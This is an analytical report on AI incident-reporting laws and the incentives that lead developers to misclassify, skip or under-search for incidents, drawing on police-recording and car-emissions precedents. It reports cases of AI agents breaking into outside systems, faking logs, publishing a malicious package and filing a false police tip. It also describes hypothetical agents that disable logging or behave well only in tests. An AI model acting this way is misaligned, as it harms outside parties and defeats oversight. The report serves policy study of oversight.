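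The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm, far short of an event that kills dozens of people. It also showed that agents could get through the defences of two technology companies without anyone directing them to, which arguably raises the risk. But most gains in capability raise the risk in that sense, as Arnold and Llerena concede, and the statute doesn't specify how large an increase is material. A company could decide in good faith that the breach met the condition or that it didn't, and would have to report it only in the first case.

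At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His office also told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". METR described the faked logs more than two weeks after the hearing, so Snow judged the deception category without the best evidence that the breach fell within it.

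METR obtained that evidence only because OpenAI gave its investigators conditional access. They could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Arnold and Llerena point out that the reporting requirement is circular, because the law requires a report only if deception is already apparent, but it often becomes clear whether an event involved deception only after an investigation.

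Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is not a neutral judge, but the agents' conduct fits the earlier bill's description of a model acting without being asked. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these triggered California's law either.

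### The same events under EU law

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* quotes an EU official as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed Brussels before going public. It is less clear whether the law required them to.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Harm to property looks like the closest fit for the Hugging Face breach. The word "indirectly" makes the EU's definition broader than California's.

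The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably did not have to be reported for this reason, while Herbosch argues that it did. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and according to MLex (2026), nobody knows how to apply the exemption when a model breaks out of a contained test and affects real systems. The AI Office nonetheless found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays in *'AI must remain under human direction'* without having verified it.

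Two events suggest how much reporting depends on the label a company first chooses. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives the independent researchers' count as 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that its models acted in ways it did not intend, and grouped it with similar cases it had already shared. But it handled the Hugging Face breach under its procedure for security incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode was neither.

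The other event concerns RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal incident report with the AI Office about RubyGems or the wiki. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. However, in a story about the wiki, ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesman confirming receipt of an incident report from OpenAI. The accounts conflict unless he was referring to the Hugging Face report. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only one of the three events, the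 one it had treated as a security incident from the start.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, criticized such rules as a burden on OpenAI's smaller rivals but said the safeguards might still be needed.

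The proposed wording describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. It would probably not cover the German wiki case, where the agents' main offence was writing on public pages, or an agent that switches off its own logging tool inside the company. OpenAI also asked for monitoring, which should raise the share of events that developers notice. Whether developers would then have to report those events would still depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

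### Control incidents and near-misses

The federal guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) starts its definition with what the agent did rather than the harm. The agent must have taken significant uninstructed action against its operator's limits or oversight during development, evaluation or use. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this definition. The hypothetical agent that switches off its logging tool arguably does too, if doing so four times in a month is "significant".

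The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. They therefore treat an agent's actions as instructed when it follows commands that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection) or responds to a secret trigger that someone planted in the model. The National Law Review frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

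The exclusion is sensible because an agent that an outsider has hijacked needs different repairs from one that breaks its limits unprompted, and a record that mixed the two would be harder to learn from. The hijacked agent may also fall under existing rules for cybersecurity incidents. But a developer has to establish the cause of an event before it can tell which record the event belongs in.

The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could have become control incidents but did not. After filing any mandatory reports, developers are to share information on incidents and near-misses voluntarily with two federal centres. The near-miss category can capture warnings that a harm-based law misses, but analysts may disagree about which events belong in it. Suppose an agent breaks out of its sandbox and a firewall stops it. One analyst may record a control incident because the agent defeated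 a control, while another may record a near-miss because the agent never left the company's network. The choice matters little for now, since both kinds of report are voluntary. If a later law made only control incidents reportable, a developer could cite the firewall's success as a reason not to report the escape.

### The incentives at each boundary

Each boundary in these definitions gives a company a reason to prefer one description of an event over another, even if everyone involved is honest. The evaluation boundary is probably the easiest to move, because the developer writes the test plans. If OpenAI's plan had listed attempts to evade monitoring, as well as hacking, among the behaviours under study, the company would have had a much better claim to the exemption. This would have taken only one more line in an internal document. The extra line might also do some good, since a team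 that lists evasion in its plan has some reason to look for it. In the EU, the corresponding boundary is whether a model is on the market, so a company gains by describing a model as still in development. Arnold and Llerena expect companies to use the most capable models internally well before the public can use them, which would make many serious events exempt.

An event classified as misuse falls outside the federal definition of a control incident. The classification can also take a risk out of California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks and crimes only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition excludes an attack of any size that a human directs a model to carry out. Many real events will have a mixed cause. If an agent reads a hostile web page and then goes well beyond what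 the page told it to do, the company can describe either the page or the agent's response as the cause. Apart from any reporting duty, developers have a commercial reason to name the page, because that points to an outside attacker rather than to their product.

Harm is harder to relabel than intent, but someone has to estimate it, and the developer often lacks the information to do so. OpenAI could not have known from its own logs what the breach cost Hugging Face. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to a "single incident", so the total also depends on how a company groups events. LawAI gives the example of one model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times. If the deaths do not arise from a single incident, the risk might not count as catastrophic. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and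 Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found a similar gap in draft EU guidance on high-risk AI systems, which assumed that each incident would come from one system and one occurrence.

Requiring reports only above a minimum level of harm also gives developers a reason to choose the lower of two plausible estimates. Car crash-reporting rules based on injuries or vehicle damage create the same incentive. Suppose a developer's estimates are unbiased but off by 20 per cent in either direction, and it investigates further only when the first estimate is above the threshold. It will correct some overestimates but leave the underestimates alone, so the record will contain too few events just above the threshold, even though every estimate was honest.

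### Which companies the duty covers

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which requirements apply to a developer, much as the definition of a reportable event determines which events get counted. LawAI's review of public information in January 2026 found only two companies above California's compute threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was also above the revenue threshold. Other companies may also have crossed the compute threshold, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

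A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could plan a training run of just under 10^26 operations. California's statute blocks the most obvious workaround by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original run. It does not count the computing power a model uses to answer questions, so a developer can still improve results by increasing that without moving closer to the threshold. The incentive to stay below the threshold probably weakens as competition favours larger runs, and a short incident report costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

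Companies have even less reason to stay below the revenue threshold, since doing so spares them the fines but not the duty to report incidents. No sensible company would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, and it can't easily split its revenue between subsidiaries because the law adds up the revenue of all affiliates. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill, which is a larger effect on it than any developer is likely to have.

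No public evidence shows that any developer has stayed under either threshold on purpose. Economists usually detect this kind of avoidance by looking for a cluster just below a limit. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found such a cluster among French firms with slightly fewer than 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. That study had data on a whole economy, but nobody can run the same test on AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their compute figures are unpublished. A single low figure would prove little, since a developer can have other reasons to use less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, and attributed this to a shift toward methods that gave better returns on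 smaller models.

### How police in England and Wales lost a fifth of reported crimes

Police records provide measured evidence of what happens when people decide what goes into a count they are judged by. Forces in England and Wales had long worked under pressure over their crime figures, and their officers and staff decided whether a call from the public became a recorded crime. In 2014, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary examined crime recording in all 43 forces for its report *Crime-recording: making the victim count*. Inspectors took a sample of reports from the public, worked out which crimes the national rules required the police to record, and checked whether the police had done so.

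The police had failed to record about 19 per cent of the crimes, which the inspectorate estimated at more than 800,000 a year. The rate was higher for violent offences, at 33 per cent, and sexual offences, at 26 per cent. Inspectors also reviewed decisions to cancel recorded crimes and judged about a fifth of those decisions wrong, including more than 200 in cases of rape.

The inspectors measured C/N at about 0.81 for all crimes and 0.67 for violence. They could do this because the forces had kept records of the original calls. In a survey, about two in five of the staff who made recording decisions said that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. But the inspectors also blamed poor knowledge of the rules, weak supervision and heavy workloads. They measured misclassification as a whole, and nobody knows exactly what share of it was deliberate.

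Police recording improved after the inspection, and the number of recorded violent crimes rose steeply over the following years. The national crime survey, which asks a sample of people about their experiences whether or not they called the police, showed no comparable rise, so the increase in the police figures was largely a change in record-keeping. Californian officials could misread a similar increase in reports if developers start to interpret "critical safety incident" more broadly, perhaps after a prosecution. No equivalent survey covers AI agents. The nearest substitute is outside researchers, such as those who found the wiki, and they see only events that leave public traces.

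### Defensive reporting

The pressures described so far would all make the record too short, but fines for missing reports can make it too long. Defensive reporting means filing doubtful or trivial cases to avoid a penalty for leaving one out. The best-known analysis of it, the economist Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), models a bank that must report suspected money laundering to the authorities.

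The bank in the model watches its customers' transactions and judges how suspicious each one is, but it can only file a report or not file one. The authority uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. It fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank failed to report, but it can't punish the bank for reporting an innocent transaction, because nobody can prove afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked at the time. Moderate fines make the bank watch its customers and report what it finds. As fines rise further, the bank reports weaker and weaker cases until the reports no longer help the authority choose, since reporting every transaction is no more informative than reporting none.

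A simplified version of the bank's choice makes the mechanism easier to see. Let p be the chance that a case is genuine, q the chance that the authority would discover a genuine case left unreported, F the fine, and c the cost of filing. Filing is worthwhile if the expected fine exceeds that cost:

p × q × F > c, or p > c / (q × F).

If the fine for not reporting a genuine case is $1 million, half of such failures are discovered and filing costs $5,000, a developer saves money on average by reporting any case with more than a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to 0.5 per cent.

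A low threshold for reporting makes each report less informative. Suppose a company has 1,000 unusual events, 10 of them serious, and the authority has the staff to investigate 20 reports. With a high threshold, the company might file 20 reports, 8 of them about serious events, and investigators would find all 8. With a low threshold, it might file 500 reports that include all 10 serious events. If the reports look alike, investigators who pick 20 at random will find, on average, fewer than one serious event.

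Takáts thinks the US record fits this account, because suspicious-activity reports multiplied as fines grew while money-laundering prosecutions fell. US depository institutions filed about 204,000 such reports in 2001 and about 567,000 in 2006, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The extra reports weren't necessarily defensive, since the attacks of September 2001 also led Congress to widen the reporting duty and banks to look harder for suspicious activity.

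AI developers have so far shown little sign of filing too many reports, and the inequality suggests why. For a bank, reporting one customer takes a little staff time. For an AI developer, c includes the attention of regulators, journalists and plaintiffs. If c is $600,000 and the expected fine for silence is $500,000, the company won't report even a case it is certain about, unless its staff comply because the law requires it. The European Commission has tried to lower c. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing the Commission's form isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

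Reporting also harms a developer more in some cases than in others, and this variation affects the quality of the record more than the average harm does. Reporting a minor fault does a developer almost no harm, whereas reporting that its agents faked their logs could do it a great deal. A company that weighs these harms will file the minor cases freely and look for reasons to leave out the damaging ones. The trivial reports can even hide the omissions. If a developer files thirty trivial reports and three of the six serious ones, an official who counts reports will think the company is unusually candid.

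## Why a duty to report findings can reduce the search for them

A company has to notice an event before it can misclassify it or leave it out of its filings. The detection rate, N/E, measures this step in the reporting chain, and it depends largely on how hard the company looks. Looking costs money, and under a reporting duty the findings may cost more. A company can avoid that second cost by searching less, without lying or breaking a rule.

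### A test that stops paying

Suppose a developer can run a test for 2 units of money. The test has a 1-in-10 chance of finding a fault, and fixing the fault early saves the developer 50 compared with fixing it late. The expected saving is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so testing leaves the developer 3 ahead on average. Now suppose the law requires it to report every fault it finds, and each report costs it 40 in lawyers' fees, staff time and bad publicity. Finding a fault then saves only 10, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than the cost of the test. A developer that cares only about money stops testing, so the authority gets no reports and the faults stay in the system.

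In general, the test pays if

p × (S − R) > c, or p > c / (S − R),

where p is the chance of finding a fault, S the saving from an early fix, R the cost of a report and c the cost of the test. With S at 50 and c at 2, the lowest chance at which testing pays rises quickly with the reporting cost.

| Cost of each report | Lowest chance of a finding at which the test pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 20 | 6.7% |
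| 30 | 10% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 50 or more | Never |

A company would first drop the searches least likely to find anything. It would keep routine checks for familiar faults and give up open-ended searches for new ones, which are probably more informative for AI agents. The developer also leaves harm to other people out of its calculation. If late discovery would cost outsiders another 100, the test is worth 0.1 × 150 − 2 = 13 to everyone together, but the developer still has no reason to run it.

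The example assumes that a fault the developer doesn't look for never comes to light. If the fault has a chance s of surfacing anyway, the developer may still incur the 40 later, so skipping the test avoids only 40 × (1 − s) on average. With these numbers, testing becomes worthwhile again once s exceeds a quarter. A reporting duty should therefore discourage testing most where outsiders are least likely to find the fault.

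### Sellers who would rather not know

Economists worked out this argument for consumer products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that when testing is free, sellers will test their products and publish the results unless the law requires them to publish any results they have. When disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller can't convincingly claim not to have tested, because a seller with a bad result would also be silent. Buyers assume the worst, so sellers test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested. They then treat the product as average, so the seller can safely avoid testing.

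*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lets the cost of testing differ between firms. In an invented example of its model, a product does its buyer harm of either 0 or 8, with equal chances, and the firm earns ((10 − h)/2)² if buyers expect harm h. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 or 1, an average of 13. A firm that doesn't test earns 9, because buyers expect the average harm of 4. Testing therefore raises the firm's average earnings by 4, before the cost of the test.

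Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of the firms test. A silent firm either has not tested or has found a harm of 8, so buyers expect a harm of about 5.3 from it, and it earns about 5.4. A firm that tests earns 25 half the time and about 5.4 otherwise, so the information is worth about 9.8 to it. A firm whose test costs 6 will run it only if it may keep a bad result to itself.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad results that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good results that firms want to publish. The benefit of voluntary disclosure matters less for safety reporting, because officials mainly want the bad results, and firms in the model do not disclose those from the extra tests. The extra tests make a system safer only if the company repairs the faults it finds.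 The model leaves out such repairs, because its firms choose how carefully to make the product before they test it. The case for tolerating silence about AI failures therefore depends on repair, which the ten-per-cent example includes.

They also find that the choice of regime makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm compensates all harm whether or not it was careless. Buyers then don't care about the risk, so a bad result loses the firm no customers. This helps little with frontier AI, because no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and much of what a developer risks by reporting comes from officials and plaintiffs rather than customers.

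Whether a reporting duty discourages a developer from looking for faults depends largely on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of finding out what a firm knows, for instance by making staff testify under oath. If a developer believes that nobody could prove what it knew, the duty gives it little reason to stop looking, since it can search, repair any fault and keep quiet. The duty discourages searching most where the state can easily discover what a company found but does not require it to look.

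### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer make firms search less. In the ten-per-cent example, a developer that must report loses 1 by testing. If the law also requires the test, with a fine of 10 for skipping it and a 1-in-5 chance of being caught, skipping costs 2 on average, so the developer tests and reports.

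A developer that must test will still prefer a bad test to a good one. Suppose a cut-down version costs 0.5 and catches one in ten of the faults the full test would find. The developer loses only 0.5 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.4 by running it. If the cut-down version satisfies the law, the developer will choose it, and the authority will receive a certificate for testing that found almost nothing. Existing product rules show how much a duty to test can leave out. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

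Article 55 of the EU's AI Act pairs its reporting duty with a duty to test. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. This largely prevents providers from avoiding findings by not testing, although they still decide much of what to test for.

California's rule on internal use requires large developers to give the state summaries only of the assessments they carry out, so a company that carries out none has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn of this incentive to avoid assessments, but would accept such a duty if the law also set minimum requirements for the assessment.

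A large developer could hardly skip assessments altogether, because California also requires it to publish and follow a framework that covers risks from internal use. But the company writes the framework, so if it promises a review before each "major" internal deployment, it can decide that deploying a new coding agent is minor. Weakening an assessment is even easier, since a team can test an agent for two hours instead of two days, or leave worrying findings in meeting notes that nobody calls an assessment.

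The incentive to avoid testing is probably modest under this duty because the summaries are confidential, and a confidential summary costs a company less than a public one. If a report costs 10 instead of 40, the test in the example brings in 4 on average, twice its cost. The regular schedule also helps. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from evaluators such as METR that periodic reports remove the reason to rush an assessment just before a release. The incentive would be much stronger if California made the summaries public without saying what an assessment must contain.

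### Investigators who write no report

Companies that do search also decide how much to write down. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how a break-in happened. US law generally keeps confidential what clients tell their lawyers to get legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and protects documents that a party prepares for an expected lawsuit. Companies that suffer a breach therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping these protections will cover the investigators' work too.

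None of the 23 lawyers in the sample always encouraged a final written report, and about half told investigators as standard practice not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers linked this practice to court rulings, notably one in 2020 about a breach at the bank Capital One, that made them doubt they could keep such reports from plaintiffs. One lawyer estimated that 75 per cent of cases produced a written report before that ruling and that at least 75 per cent now produced none.

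Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report if the company had been well protected, and several would avoid one if its security had been extremely poor or its response negligent. A researcher who collected only the written reports would therefore learn most about the companies with the least to hide. Lawyers also influenced the wording. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

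Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They recruited many of the lawyers they interviewed from firms that insurers recommend. These lawyers were particularly likely to avoid reports, so the figure of about half may be too high for lawyers in general. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, because recording made participants uncomfortable, but they sent every participant a summary and had to make only minor changes.

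The pressure in these interviews came mainly from private lawsuits. Regulation sometimes encouraged reports instead, since some lawyers would commission one for a heavily regulated client to show officials that it had responded properly. An AI reporting duty could also encourage reports from companies confident of their conduct, but it would do less to encourage one from a company that had ignored four warnings before an agent escaped.

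### What a developer can keep or discard

Legal privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts, so a lawyer can usually keep an analysis of a log confidential but not the log itself. An AI developer produces several kinds of raw record when it tests agents. Transcripts contain the instructions, the model's written reasoning and the commands it ran. Network logs list the outside machines it contacted, and configuration files show what access the test was meant to have. Saved versions of the model let researchers run the test again.

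A developer has ordinary reasons to delete some of its records. Storage costs money, and transcripts of real use may contain customers' private data. A lawyer who worries about transcripts has another reason to recommend routine deletion well before anything goes wrong, because US courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. Routine deletion can then remove evidence of a particular event without anyone deciding to destroy it.

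The transcripts matter because they record a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The test machine should have had no internet access but did, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. A network log would have shown the upload, but the transcript also shows that the model wrote early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Engineers can use that passage to change the model's training, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it to argue that Anthropic's product had recognised the danger and gone ahead. Anthropic nevertheless promised to publish a lightly redacted version of the transcript.

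Lawsuits can follow disclosure. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. The case is weak evidence that disclosure causes lawsuits, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI took responsibility, and silence might have led to a worse lawsuit later.

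### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Contrary to what one would expect from the testing example, AI developers in 2026 searched old records for their own failures and published what they found, although the events fell below the threshold of the state laws. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Anthropic's search is better documented.

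On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's staff began going through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found six runs that led to break-ins at three organisations, in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had set up. They notified the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The two organisations they had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

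Some of these runs dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months. Once its staff looked, they found it in about a day. Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of transcripts would have helped catch the problem sooner. Detecting these events depended far more on someone deciding to search than on how difficult the search was.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's search also missed a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR's investigation of the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Without the outside investigation, Anthropic might not have found it.

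PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how it then extended its scan from cybersecurity tests to many other cases in which a model could have reached the internet. The company found no incidents as severe as the earlier ones and then widened the search to less severe cases. The resulting report, published on 9 October, covers events that few definitions of a reportable incident would include. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model exploited a flaw in a university's public analysis tool to finish its calculations, and another used access tokens from a local government's website to reach property data that normally costs money.

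The false police tip came from the same widened search. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the message before it reached investigators.

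Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the automated process that had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew of the tip. The remaining nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but exceeded New York's 72-hour limit, had either law covered the event. The delay was partly because Anthropic first searched the tests most likely to contain serious incidents, and the tip came from a routine exercise in using web pages.

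| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Up to 3 months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after | 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 10 weeks |
| 19 visa applications on a live US government site | August 2025 | Late September 2026, on the White House's account | 13 months |
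| One further visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026, on the White House's account | 4 months or more |

Given these gaps, a 60-day deletion schedule would have erased the police tip's transcript 12 days before Anthropic found it. A six-month limit would have erased the records of the January break-in, and even a one-year limit would have erased those of the 19 visa applications. The table lists only events Anthropic found, so it can't show how many its search missed or how long those have gone unnoticed.

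### Why developers disclosed what they did not have to

In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, disclosure of these events was voluntary in the US, because no binding US rule required Anthropic to tell the public about them. The EU's duty may have applied. Their model fits the wide search that developers carried out while they were free to keep quiet about the results. It seems to fit the later disclosure badly, because the firms in the model publish only good news.

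In the model, a firm discloses a result when it is better than what people would assume from silence, so it can disclose bad news if people expect worse. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, people had reason to suspect every company that tested its models on hacking, and an account of break-ins that used weak passwords and no new vulnerability may have been better than what they would otherwise have assumed. In its July post, Anthropic contrasts its own search with OpenAI's breach, describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and notes that the newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic also urges other laboratories to conduct similar reviews, which makes their silence look worse.

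Another motive was the chance that someone else would disclose what had happened. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of the institute's own tests. The tip website had a record of the police tip, and the State Department had received the visa forms. In the testing example this chance is s, and a developer that puts it above a quarter should search even if each report costs 40. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves.

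Financial law may push in the same direction. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that investors can sue for withholding bad news, and conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information into capital markets. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, according to Hoefer's article, and a company about to sell shares has good reason not to leave old incidents for new shareholders to discover. No document shows that this influenced the timing, and the search had begun three months before the filing.

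Anthropic says it wanted to find out whether its models had done what OpenAI's did, and to fix the cause. That is also plausible, because a cybersecurity test with accidental internet access gives misleading results, so the company needed to know about the fault even if nobody outside heard of it. In October it extended its ban on internet access to all internal evaluations.

Federal pressure explains less of Anthropic's decision to report than it might seem. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the White House announced its demand for notification on 9 October, in response to Anthropic's disclosures that day. Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police two days earlier. However, political attention was high by then, and Anthropic had signed the White House accord on internal controls the day after it discovered the tip.

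These motives are hard to separate, because Anthropic was searching for models that had reached the internet. Most of the events it found had touched other people's systems, so outsiders might discover them, and they were also the events that most needed fixing. Disclosing events that left no trace outside the company would be better evidence of candour. The faked logs at OpenAI left no such trace, and the public learned of them from METR's investigation. It is also impossible to count the developers that searched and said nothing, or that decided in July not to search.

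The October demand for immediate notice discourages companies from starting a review like Anthropic's, because a company that searches more widely will have more to explain. Developers are most likely to skip the last stage, in which Anthropic's staff, having found no further serious cases, looked for minor ones. A developer that stops before that stage will have fewer incidents to report, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether it was safer or searched less.

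## When the system is tuned to the reported measure

A developer can also lower its count of reportable events by changing the AI system itself. Reporting requirements are meant to encourage such changes, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether a change made the system safer or only lowered the count.

The developer of the hypothetical coding agent that switches off a logging tool can fix the cause, perhaps by speeding up the tool so that it no longer slows the agent down. The developer can instead train the agent in a way that stops the alerts but not the interference. The agent can also come to leave the logs alone in tests but interfere with them in ordinary use, even if nobody at the company intends it.

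Suppose that over a year the agent interferes with its logs 60 times in tests, where staff notice every case, and 40 times in ordinary use, where they notice half.

| Change to the agent | Events in tests | Events in ordinary use | Events noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Developer removes half the causes | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Developer suppresses half the signs | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent behaves well in tests only | 0 | 40 | 20 |

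An agent that behaves well only in tests produces the shortest record of the four, but its users are no better off. An official who saw only the last column couldn't tell whether the developer had removed the causes of a problem or just suppressed its signs.

### Laboratory and road figures for European cars

Vehicle emissions are the best-measured example, because researchers can compare the official figure with the fuel drivers buy. Carbon dioxide emissions follow directly from the fuel burned, so the two are in effect one measure. In the official European test, a driver runs the car on laboratory rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. For about a decade the test served mainly to inform buyers and to limit other pollutants. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide figure of each carmaker's sales, and several countries tied car taxes to the same figure. Carmakers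 that left their fleets unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured on-road fuel use from 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of whom drove company cars. The gap in the table is the percentage by which on-road fuel use exceeded the official figure, averaged over the cars released in each year.

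| Release year | Gap | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 or earlier | 12% | |
| 2005 | 16% | |
| 2006 | 22% (imprecise estimate) | |
| 2007 | 19% | EU announces its standard |
| 2008 | 21% | France and Spain tie taxes or subsidies to the figure |
| 2009 | 30% | EU passes the standard into law; Germany changes its road tax |
| 2010 | 34% | The Netherlands changes its registration tax |
| 2011 | 35% | |
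| 2012 | 47% | EU begins enforcement |
| 2013 | 53% | |
| 2014 | 54% | |

Between 2006 and 2014 the official fuel consumption of new cars fell from 6.2 to less than 4 litres per 100 kilometres. Fuel consumption on the road fell only from about 6.5 to 5.9 litres after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the measured gains since the policy began were false.

Much of the gaming was probably legal. Carmakers paid the test laboratories, and the rules did not expressly forbid them from submitting a modified car. According to press and industry accounts, testers removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres. These changes improved the test results without improving the cars sold to customers.

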